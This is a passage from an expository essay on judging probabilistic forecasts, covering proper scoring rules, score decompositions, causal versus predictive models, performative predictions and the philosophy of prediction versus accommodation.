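3. The height of the line above any other $q$ is the expected loss of someone who holds probability $q$ but says 30%. The line lies above the arch everywhere except at 0.3, so that person would do better to be honest.

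Any other arch that curves downwards along its whole length also gives a strictly proper rule, and, under some technical conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from such an arch. The logarithmic score comes from the arch $-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares about the expected score. Suppose a prize goes to whoever has the lower Brier loss on a single day, and a rival has forecast a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who agrees with the rival can say 29% and have a 70% chance of winning, since they win if the day is dry. Forecasters who dislike risk may also report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites a study by Bickel in which such forecasters departed least from their honest opinions under the logarithmic score.

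### Why a raw score says little

The line of algebra that proves honesty best has a second use. Suppose that rain has a true probability $q$, the one given by the data-generating process. The expected Brier loss is then $q(1-q)$, which no forecaster can remove, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. The expected logarithmic loss splits in the same way:

$$\underbrace{-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{unavoidable}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{distance from the truth}}$$

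The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true chance is 30% and the forecast is 10%, the expected Brier loss is 0.21 + 0.04 and the expected logarithmic loss is about 0.61 + 0.15.

The unavoidable part of the loss can be much larger than the rest. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day has an average Brier loss of about 0.01. Someone who correctly gives a 50% chance of heads for each toss of a fair coin has a loss of 0.25. The coin forecaster's loss is higher only because coin tosses are harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same situations.

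When two forecasters are compared on the same days, the part of the expected Brier loss that neither can avoid, $q(1-q)$, cancels, where $q$ is the true probability of the event. If they give probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the expected difference between their losses is $(p_A-q)^2-(p_B-q)^2$. A tester with a long record can therefore estimate which forecaster was closer to the true probabilities on average, without knowing those probabilities. People who doubt that true probabilities exist, as Dawid does, can still compare the total losses. But the totals don't show how far the better forecaster is from the true probabilities.

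The rival forecast can be very simple, such as the same probability for every question. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a language model to forecast news events, such as whether a tariff would end by a given date. The best version had an average Brier loss of 0.165 on 965 new questions, which means little without a comparison. Since 28.5% of the events happened, a forecast of 28.5% for every question would have scored 0.204. The model's loss was about a fifth lower.

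Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's loss to the loss of a reference forecast, usually the long-run frequency. Dividing by the reference loss can make the score improper. Suppose the reference forecast is a 30% chance of rain and the skill score is calculated for a single day. The forecaster's squared error is divided by 0.49 if the day is wet but by only 0.09 if it is dry, so errors on dry days count more than five times as much. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 50% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 16%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the reference loss instead of dividing by it removes the incentive, since the forecaster can't change the number subtracted.

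The economist Robin Hanson used the same subtraction to design a kind of prediction market, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) describe in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The market keeps one public forecast, which anyone may replace. Once the outcome is known, each person who replaced the forecast receives the improvement in score over the previous one, or pays the difference if the score got worse.

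### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose that 30 of 100 days are wet. A says 30% every day. B says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's average Brier loss is

$$0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21,$$

while B's total is $24 \times 0.16 + 16 \times 0.36 + 6 \times 0.81 + 54 \times 0.01 = 15$, or 0.15 a day.

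Murphy's decomposition, also from 1973, explains the gap of 0.06. Group the days by forecast. Let $n_k$ be the number of days in group $k$, $p_k$ the forecast on those days, $\bar x_k$ the share of them that were wet, and $\bar x$ the share of all $n$ days that were wet. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-p_i)^2 = \underbrace{\bar x(1-\bar x)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar x_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar x_k-\bar x)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

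The derivation repeats the proof of propriety inside each group, with the observed share of wet days in place of $q$. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is 0.21 for every forecaster. Miscalibration is zero for both A and B. A's resolution is also zero, because all the days fall into a single group. B's resolution is $0.4 \times 0.3^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2^2 = 0.06$, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

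It helps to add C, who sorts the days exactly as B does but says 90% instead of 60% and 30% instead of 10%.

| Forecaster | Forecast on 40 days (24 wet) | Forecast on 60 days (6 wet) | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 90% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

A and C have the same score, but only C can tell wet days from dry ones. C's fault is also much easier to repair, because the user can replace each of C's forecasts with the share of wet days among the earlier days on which C gave that forecast. Foster and Hart proved that, in the long run, this correction removes at least as much loss as the miscalibration added, whatever the weather. Relabelling A's forecasts in this way can't improve them. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) makes a similar case about banks, whose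 backtests of risk models mostly check calibration, and recommends also checking how well the forecasts discriminate.

Jochen Bröcker extended Murphy's split from squared error to every proper score in 2009, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. For the logarithmic score, the uncertainty in the example is 0.611 nats a day and B's resolution is 0.147, so B's loss is 0.464. Over 100 days the gap between A and B comes to 14.66 nats. Since $e^{14.66}$ is about 2.3 million, B's forecasts gave the actual sequence of wet and dry days a probability about 2.3 million times as high as A's did. This is the likelihood ratio between them, and a gambler who bet on B's forecasts at A's odds would have turned £1 into about £2.3 million.

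B did better on average, but A had the lower loss on 22 days: the 16 dry days on which B had forecast a 60% chance of rain and the 6 wet days on which B had forecast 10%. If the days are independent, the standard error of the average Brier gap is about 0.021, so the gap of 0.06 is nearly three standard errors from zero. The likelihood ratio of 2.3 million to one is much more dramatic, but it compares two exact sets of probabilities as if one had to be right. The standard error helps us judge whether B's average advantage could be luck, even if both sets are wrong. Economists have often used tests of this kind since a 1995 paper by Diebold and Mariano.

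Forecaster B can score much better than forecaster A without understanding the weather better, because B may have a barometer that A lacks. If A knows only that about 30% of days are wet, a 30% chance of rain is the right forecast given that information. A better score can come from more accurate probabilities or from more information, so a tester comparing two models of the weather should give them the same information.

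### Running totals and the prequential principle

The scoring view fits easily with Dawid's because a running total of losses depends only on forecasts and outcomes, so it obeys the weak prequential principle. Dawid and Vovk included a test based on such a total in their list of acceptable tests. In their version, someone uses each forecast to choose the action that would be best if the forecast were right, then adds up the losses from those actions. They suggest rejecting a forecaster whose total loss exceeds a rival's by an amount that grows without limit.

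A tester can also try to grade a forecaster without any rival, by comparing the actual loss with the loss that the forecaster should have expected. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) calls the score of a forecast against outcomes drawn from the forecast itself its *self-score*. For the Brier score, the expected self-score on day $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the actual loss differs from it by

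$$(x_i-p_i)(1-2p_i).$$

These differences should average out to about zero, but this is a weak check. For a forecast of 50% the difference is zero whatever happens, so someone who says 50% every day has exactly the expected loss even if it never rains. Comparing this forecaster with a rival who says 10% would reveal the problem at once, because the rival would have a lower loss on every dry day.

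The logarithmic score has a special connection with Bayesian statistics. The probability that a theory gives to a whole sequence is the product of its successive forecasts:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. When a forecaster averages over a theory's unknown parameters, as Alice does with the bias of her coin, Bayesians call the resulting probability the *marginal likelihood*. They compare theories by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, the Bayes factor.

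For example, suppose Alice's box shows white in three of ten rounds. Multiplying her forecasts together gives 1/1,320, whichever three rounds were white. A rival who said 50% every time gets 1/1,024, which is slightly better, because Alice's early forecasts scored poorly while she was learning the bias. If the box shows white in 30 of 100 rounds, Alice's product is more than 400 times her rival's. So a Bayesian who computes a marginal likelihood is already grading forecasts, even if all the data arrived years ago. Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery conclude that Bayes factors can compare forecasting rules of any kind, including ones not based on a statistical model. The British statistician I. J. Good had made the connection in 1952, when he called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence".

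In *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, Clarke and Yao (2023) give a related reason to forecast as Alice does. If her probabilities for the possible biases are right, no other forecast has a smaller average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. They also require a predictor to be accurate to within its own stated uncertainty, even if it beats its rivals. If it isn't, they would discredit it and any model it came from. This requirement seems sensible, since a predictor can beat its rivals and still be bad.

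### When two proper rules disagree

The main objection to comparing forecasters by score is that the result depends on the rule. All strictly proper rules give the true probabilities the best expected score, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose frost occurs on 10 of 100 nights. Forecaster D gives a 1% chance of frost every night, and forecaster E gives 25%. D has the better Brier score, but E has the better logarithmic score.

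| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| E | 25% | 0.113 | 0.398 |

D does better on the Brier score, because its forecast of 1% is closer than E's 25% to the actual frost rate of 10%. E does better on the logarithmic score, because D loses 4.6 nats on each frosty night and E loses only 1.4. Over the 100 nights, the likelihood ratio is about 1,300 in E's favour. If frost keeps coming on one night in ten and both forecasts stay the same, the two scores will continue to rank D and E in opposite orders, however much data is collected.

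B does at least as well as A under every proper rule, because both are calibrated and B's groups divide up A's single group. In Savage's drawing, the average height of an arch at 60% and 10%, weighted by the number of days, can't exceed its height at 30%. But calibration alone doesn't guarantee that all proper rules will rank two sets of forecasts the same way. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) constructed two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, another strictly proper rule.

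Waghmare and Ziegel reply that the disagreement is unsurprising and unavoidable, because forecasts can be wrong in many ways and somebody has to decide which are worse. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) similarly frames the question as which type of imperfect forecast the user should prefer.

The decision at stake can often settle which forecaster is better. Suppose a frost would destroy £100 worth of a gardener's plants, and covering them for the night costs £5. It's worth covering them whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. A gardener who trusts E covers them every night and spends £500 over the 100 nights. One who trusts D never covers them and loses £1,000. If covering costs £20 instead, the gardener who trusts E still covers them every night, since 25% is above 20%, and spends £2,000. The gardener who trusts D still loses £1,000. So E is the better forecaster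 for the first garden and D for the second.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper rule for yes-or-no events, under mild conditions, amounts to a weighted sum over gardens like these. Let $t$ be the probability above which it pays to act. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(p,x)\,dt,$$

where $L_t$ is $1-t$ if the event happens and the forecast was below $t$, $t$ if it doesn't happen and the forecast was above $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(t)$ is how much the rule counts decisions with threshold $t$. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score uses weights proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$, which are much larger near 0 and 1. D leads to the wrong decision when the threshold is between 1% and 10%, and E when it is between 10% and 25%. The logarithmic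 score gives more weight to the low thresholds, where D goes wrong, and so ranks E first.

A tester who knows which decision a forecast will inform can therefore build the scoring rule from the losses involved in that decision. Foster and Hart point out that any decision problem produces a proper rule in this way. But many forecasts have thousands of users with different losses, and the tester may not know any of those losses. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes the literature on choosing a rule as very sparse compared with the literature on which rules are proper.

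Some statisticians favor *local* rules on principle. These rules use only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for them. With continuous outcomes such as temperature, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper local rule. José Bernardo defended locality in 1979 as the right way to judge a scientist's conclusions. Many meteorologists disagree. If the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, they want a forecaster who expected 19 °C to score better than one who expected 5 °C, even if both gave the same small probability to 20 °C. They often use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier losses for whether the temperature will be below each possible value.

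The logarithmic score also has no upper limit. A single wrong forecast of 0% gives an infinite loss, which no later success can make up for. This is reasonable if a forecast of 0% means that the event can't happen, but it's harsh on someone who rounded down from 0.4%. Testers often set a floor. Turtel and colleagues replaced forecasts below 0.1% with 0.1%, which limits the loss to about 6.9 nats.

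Their experiment also suggests how much the choice of rule matters when a forecaster learns from its scores. They trained the same model with five strictly proper rules and changed nothing else. The versions trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score each did best on their own rule, but the margins were tiny (0.1648 against 0.1653 in Brier loss). A rule that puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50% did clearly worse, with a Brier loss of 0.173 and about twice the calibration error of the version trained on the logarithmic score. Most of the comparison used a single training run for each rule, so the small differences may be noise. The last rule's poor result is easier to explain, because most of the events were unlikely and that rule hardly distinguishes between low probabilities.

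When nobody can say which decisions matter, the tester can report several scores, along with Murphy's decomposition. If one forecaster wins on all of them, as B does against A, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the scores conflict, as with D and E, the forecasters have different faults, and the user can ask which fault would do more harm. The tester should name the rules before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can often find a rule that favours the forecaster they like.

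Reporting more scores doesn't help with very rare events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) about forecasts of quantities such as the height of a river. Under weak conditions, for any true distribution and any proper scoring rule, a false distribution can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible and still be wrong about how quickly the probabilities of extreme values shrink. So the flood-barrier designers in Davis's example couldn't rely on scores either, even after decades of forecasts.

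## The view that good forecasts are not enough

Alice and Bob make identical forecasts about the sealed box, although at least one of them is wrong about what is in it. The best argument that such mistakes matter is that anyone who wants to change something needs to know what would happen if they did, and they may not be able to learn this just by watching.

### One record, two causal models

Suppose 30% of days are stormy, and a barometer's needle reads low before 90% of storms but on only 10% of other days. Erin thinks approaching storms push the needle down. Frank thinks a low needle causes storms. Both have studied the same long record and agree about how often each combination of needle reading and weather occurs.

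| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle low | 27% | 7% | 34% |
| Needle high | 3% | 63% | 66% |

Erin and Frank both forecast a storm with probability 27/34, or about 79%, after a low reading and 3/66, or about 5%, after a high one. These are good forecasts, with an average Brier loss of about 0.08, compared with 0.21 for someone who says 30% every day. No scoring rule can separate Erin from Frank, because they always give the same number.

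Now suppose that somebody holds the needle down with a finger. Erin still gives a 30% chance of a storm, because the finger has no effect on the weather and the reading no longer carries any information about it. Frank says 79%. Statisticians write $do(\text{low})$ for forcing the needle low, to distinguish it from seeing a low reading:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) \approx 0.79 \text{ for both}, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = \begin{cases} 0.30 & \text{for Erin} \\ 0.79 & \text{for Frank.} \end{cases}$$

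Frank and Erin's disagreement could be expensive. If each storm costs a harbour £1,000, Frank would pay £50 a day for a clamp that holds the barometer needle high, because he expects it to cut storms from 30% of days to about 5% and save about £255 a day. Erin thinks the clamp is worthless, but Frank's excellent forecasting record gives him no reason to doubt his plan.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a causal model as one that gives probabilities for what people observe and for what would happen under every intervention. It cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that observations alone almost never settle every question about interventions. Extra assumptions can help. Most people would reject Frank's theory at once, using what they already know about needles and weather.

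Testing one intervention may not be enough to distinguish two models either. Real barometers respond to air pressure, which also affects storms. Someone who knows this agrees with Erin that holding the needle does nothing, but disagrees with her about whether a storm created by other means would move the needle.

In machine learning, too, a system can predict well without an accurate model of its environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes between models that learn regularities from passive observation, such as video, and models that predict how the environment responds to actions. A model that predicts well may also fail to represent hidden quantities. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to fix this problem in a neural network that forecast planetary orbits accurately without representing gravitational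 force.

### Economic forecasts and economic policy

Economists have argued for decades about whether good predictions are enough. In a 1953 essay on method, the economist Milton Friedman argued that people should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He gave the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by supposing that the player works out the angles from the laws of mechanics, although no player does this. Friedman thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to maximise their profits.

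Friedman wanted theories to correctly predict the consequences of a change in circumstances. A good record of passive forecasting was not enough for him, though he is often cited in support of judging models by forecasts alone. Frank's theory would fail Friedman's test if someone interfered with the needle.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of the day forecast well over short periods, but argued that this had nothing to do with whether they could predict the effects of a new policy. The models relied on patterns in how people had behaved under old policies, and people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this critique a turning point in macroeconomics.

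Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, so people expect 2%. A forecaster who has never thought about expectations can still forecast unemployment perfectly by subtracting inflation from 7%. A government that trusts this rule may raise inflation permanently to 5%, hoping for 2% unemployment. But once people expect 5% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

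Lucas's critique shows that a model's long record of accurate forecasts under one policy may be very weak evidence of its accuracy under another. It doesn't show that economists should ignore forecasts, because a model with realistic-looking consumers and firms can also be wrong and still has to be checked.

### What competence implies

If acting well requires knowledge of causes, competent action should be evidence of that knowledge. Richens and Everitt proved a result of this kind for an agent, either a person or a program, that sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision. The decision affects the agent's payoff but not the environment. Before the decision, somebody may intervene on any of the environment's variables, for example by fixing its value, shifting it, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows which intervention took place but gets no practice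 in the altered environment.

Suppose that the agent makes the best possible decision after every intervention of this kind, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. Then, for almost all such problems, an observer can work out from the agent's decisions alone which of the variables that affect the payoff cause which others, and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much payoffs vary but never their average.

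The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a harbourmaster can keep the boats in, which costs £50, or send them out, which costs £100 if there is a storm. Keeping them in is cheaper when the chance of a storm is above 50%. If somebody holds the needle low and tells the harbourmaster, a harbourmaster who thinks like Erin sends the boats out, while one who thinks like Frank keeps them in. An observer can measure probabilities in a similar way. Suppose the barometer is covered, the chance of a storm is 30%, and a machine causes a storm with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of a storm is then $q + 0.3(1-q)$, which reaches 50% when $q$ is 2/7. If the harbourmaster switches at 2/7, the observer can work backwards to the 30%.

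Agents that are slightly worse than optimal reveal an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for all these interventions.

The theorem arguably assumes part of its conclusion, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention has already passed a very demanding test of causal knowledge. It's still surprising that a single decision can reveal how hidden variables affect one another. The larger limitation is that few agents are that competent. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error. A doctor who copes with a few such changes probably knows some of the relevant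 causes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a full causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer can then recover each transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices with an error of at most

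$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition has a probability of 30% and the agent has $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 0.7 points for goals of 10,001 steps.

The observer gets this information by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The observer gives it a goal it can achieve either by turning left now and having the door open on at most $k$ of its next 100 pushes, or by turning right now and having the door open on more than $k$ of them. A competent robot turns right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large. It switches when $k$ is around 30, so the observer can infer that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

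The long sequences are essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities, even roughly, from the choices of an agent that is only good at goals for the next step. But an agent that falls short of the theorem's conditions can still reveal a good deal. When the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

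This theorem gives a model that predicts what the agent's own actions do, but not a full causal model. An agent that can clamp the needle and is competent at goals involving storms must know that clamping is useless. An agent that can't touch the needle might do equally well with Erin's theory or Frank's. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two variables that change together causes the other, so coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. They also don't claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

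*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between turning left and turning right always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice reveals nothing.

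The extension to hidden states depends on what the goals refer to. If a goal refers to the hidden states themselves, a competent agent needs the right probabilities for them, even if it can never tell whether it has succeeded. If goals refer only to observations, it may not need them. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly on such goals while knowing nothing about the states. Testing for competence therefore doesn't solve the problem of Alice and Bob, who can both perform perfectly on any task that depends only on what the untouched box shows.

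### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that forecasts that a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate as a result, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can also affect what they describe, though rain forecasts don't change the weather.

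Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, and that publishing it makes the true chance of a run $0.1 + 0.8p$. The only forecast that is correct once people have read it is 50%, since $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Yet the Brier score rewards almost anything else. The expected loss is

$$0.1 + 0.6\,p(1-p),$$

which is highest at exactly 50%.

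| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Unavoidable loss | Loss from error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who says 0% or 100% is wrong by ten percentage points but makes the outcome much easier to predict. Honest forecasts usually get the best expected score because the forecaster can't change how uncertain the outcome is, but here the forecaster can. The Brier score also gives forecasts of 0% and 100% the same expected score, although the difference certainly matters to the bank's customers. The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem, because the forecasts that score best under it are about 4% and 96%, and the true chance after a forecast of 4% is about 13%.

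Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast has a worse expected score than some other forecast. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was typically off by a substantial amount. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-consistent one, but these rules attach enormously higher stakes to some probabilities than to others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness.

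One remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking its own influence into account. The newspaper could publish a forecast, see how often runs follow at comparable banks, and publish that frequency next time. The forecast would go from 90% to 82%, then to about 76%, and so on towards 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of this kind converges if the forecast's influence is weak enough and the loss function is suitably curved. But it may converge to a forecast with a terrible score, as 50% has here. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases where methods of this kind converge to the model with the highest loss.

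Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts, meaning forecasts that are correct if published. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a possible bank run, these are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining from a forecast of 50% would lead to 10%, and retraining from 70% would lead to 90%. All three forecasts would pass a calibration test, but a bank is much safer with a 10% chance of a run than with a 90% chance.

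Social scientists have worried that forecasts can change outcomes since at least 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts can defeat themselves and that accurate economic forecasts are therefore generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts that affect outcomes can still be calibrated. Perdomo has since shown how to find such forecasts efficiently, without knowing how people will react, if the forecaster may choose its forecasts partly at random. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass every calibration test based on the available information and yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. So when forecasts affect outcomes, calibration may mean only that the forecasts are consistent with the reactions they cause.

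If a small change in a forecast can abruptly change how people react, there may be no single correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. A forecast above 50% leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, and a lower forecast leads to no distancing and many cases, so any forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it, because the announcement affects cases only through the government's choice.

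A forecaster may gain by lying. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products the forecaster rates more likely to succeed, and the real chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. One who rates the better product at 20% and the other at its real 25% gets the company to launch the worse product, and has an expected loss of about 0.19. The record will look perfectly calibrated, because the worse product succeeds a quarter of the time and nobody checks the 20%. Boeken and colleagues discuss several remedies. The company could pay the forecaster according to its profits, or use repeated outcomes to estimate the unavoidable loss and leave it out of the score. It could also sometimes choose a product at random, so that it checks both forecasts.

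### The dark room

An agent that can move around has an even easier way to improve its score. If its only goal is to predict its observations well, it can find a dark, silent room and stay there. It will correctly forecast more darkness and silence, with a loss of nearly zero, while the best possible forecaster of coin tosses has a much higher loss. So an agent may have an excellent record because it has avoided situations that are hard to predict.

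Philosophers and neuroscientists have raised the *dark room problem* against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that animals act to make their observations less surprising. If the theory were right, they argue, an animal should stay in a dark room, where little unexpected happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal born expecting regular meals and a certain body temperature would find starving in the dark very surprising, so it would leave. This reply uses inborn expectations to explain what other theories explain with desires, and critics complain that someone could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations.

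Another reply is to reward the agent for improving its forecasts instead of for having accurate ones. In a dark room, its forecasts would soon stop improving, and so the reward would stop too. Rewarding the agent for being surprised would be a mistake, because it might then watch television static indefinitely. Static is always surprising, but after a while the agent can't get any better at predicting it.

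The simplest answer is for the tester to choose the surroundings. If the tester sends every agent through the same rooms, an agent can't gain by avoiding the hard ones. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the same precaution for scores, and it matters even more when forecasters can choose what they will have to forecast.

### Forecasts of interventions are forecasts too

Dawid's answer, that a tester can check forecasts about interventions by intervening, works well for Erin and Frank. Although centuries of watching could not settle their disagreement, the tester could settle it by holding the needle low for 20 randomly chosen days. Erin expects about 6 storms on those days and Frank about 16. If there are 6, the likelihood ratio is about 80,000 to one in Erin's favour.

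In Dawid's account, a causal theory is just an ambitious kind of probability theory, in which certain probabilities stay the same in different circumstances, which he calls *regimes*. For example, doctors might give aspirin to some patients with headaches, withhold it from others, and let a third group decide for themselves. A simple causal theory is that headaches last equally long among people who take aspirin, whether the patient or the doctor made the choice, and that the same is true among people who don't take it. Researchers can check this by comparing patients who chose with those who didn't. If their results differ, perhaps because people choose aspirin only for their worst headaches, researchers can look for another variable, such as how bad the headache was at the start, that accounts for the difference.

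The answer also applies to Lucas's critique, since an economist can forecast what will happen under a new policy and check the forecast if the government adopts it. It helps with performative forecasts too. In the bank example, the accurate model is the whole rule $0.1 + 0.8p$, which a forecaster can't express by publishing a single number. The forecaster could instead give the rule privately to a tester, who could check it by publishing different forecasts for many similar banks. Even the theorems about competent agents fit Dawid's approach, because the observer learns about the agent's model only from what the agent does in different situations.

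I think this answer succeeds in principle, but it changes the test a great deal.

 

Testing a prediction about the effects of an intervention requires someone to carry it out, whereas other forecasts can be tested by waiting. Nobody can start bank runs to improve a model, and a country can't try two monetary policies in the same year. There are also far more possible interventions than anyone could carry out. When a company asks people or AI systems to predict the results of several actions, it usually takes only one of them and never learns whether the other forecasts were right. To trust those forecasts, it has to assume that what it learned from the actions it took also applies to the ones it didn't take.

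Dawid also accepts that some causal claims can't be tested, and he would give them up. Suppose that half of all headaches clear within an hour with aspirin, and half do without it. Aspirin might do nothing, or it might cure every headache that would have lasted and prolong every headache that would have cleared. No trial can show which theory is right, because nobody can both take aspirin and not take it for the same headache. Dawid regards the difference between the theories as metaphysical, and thinks there is no need to distinguish theories when no evidence could do so. That is easier to accept when choosing a treatment for future patients than when a court has to decide whether a drug caused one patient's injury.

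## Whether it matters that the forecast came before the outcome

The tests described so far require a forecaster to state its probabilities before the outcomes, but people often judge scientific theories by how well they fit facts already known. Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* data if the theorist designed it to fit them. Since the nineteenth century, they have argued about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting data than for accommodating them.

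The order of events is only a rough guide to whether a theory predicted a fact or was built to fit it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but Einstein seems not to have used the oddity in constructing the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, therefore treats the oddity as something the theory predicted, in line with most of the recent literature.

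### The dispute between Whewell and Mill

The English philosopher William Whewell argued that a theory that predicts a surprising result must be true, because it couldn't do so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not make much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) follows the argument into the twentieth century. Karl Popper admired relativity because its predictions could have failed, whereas he thought the followers of Marx and Freud could adjust their theories to explain anything. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to a whole series of theories, asking whether each new version predicted new facts and whether any of those predictions came true.

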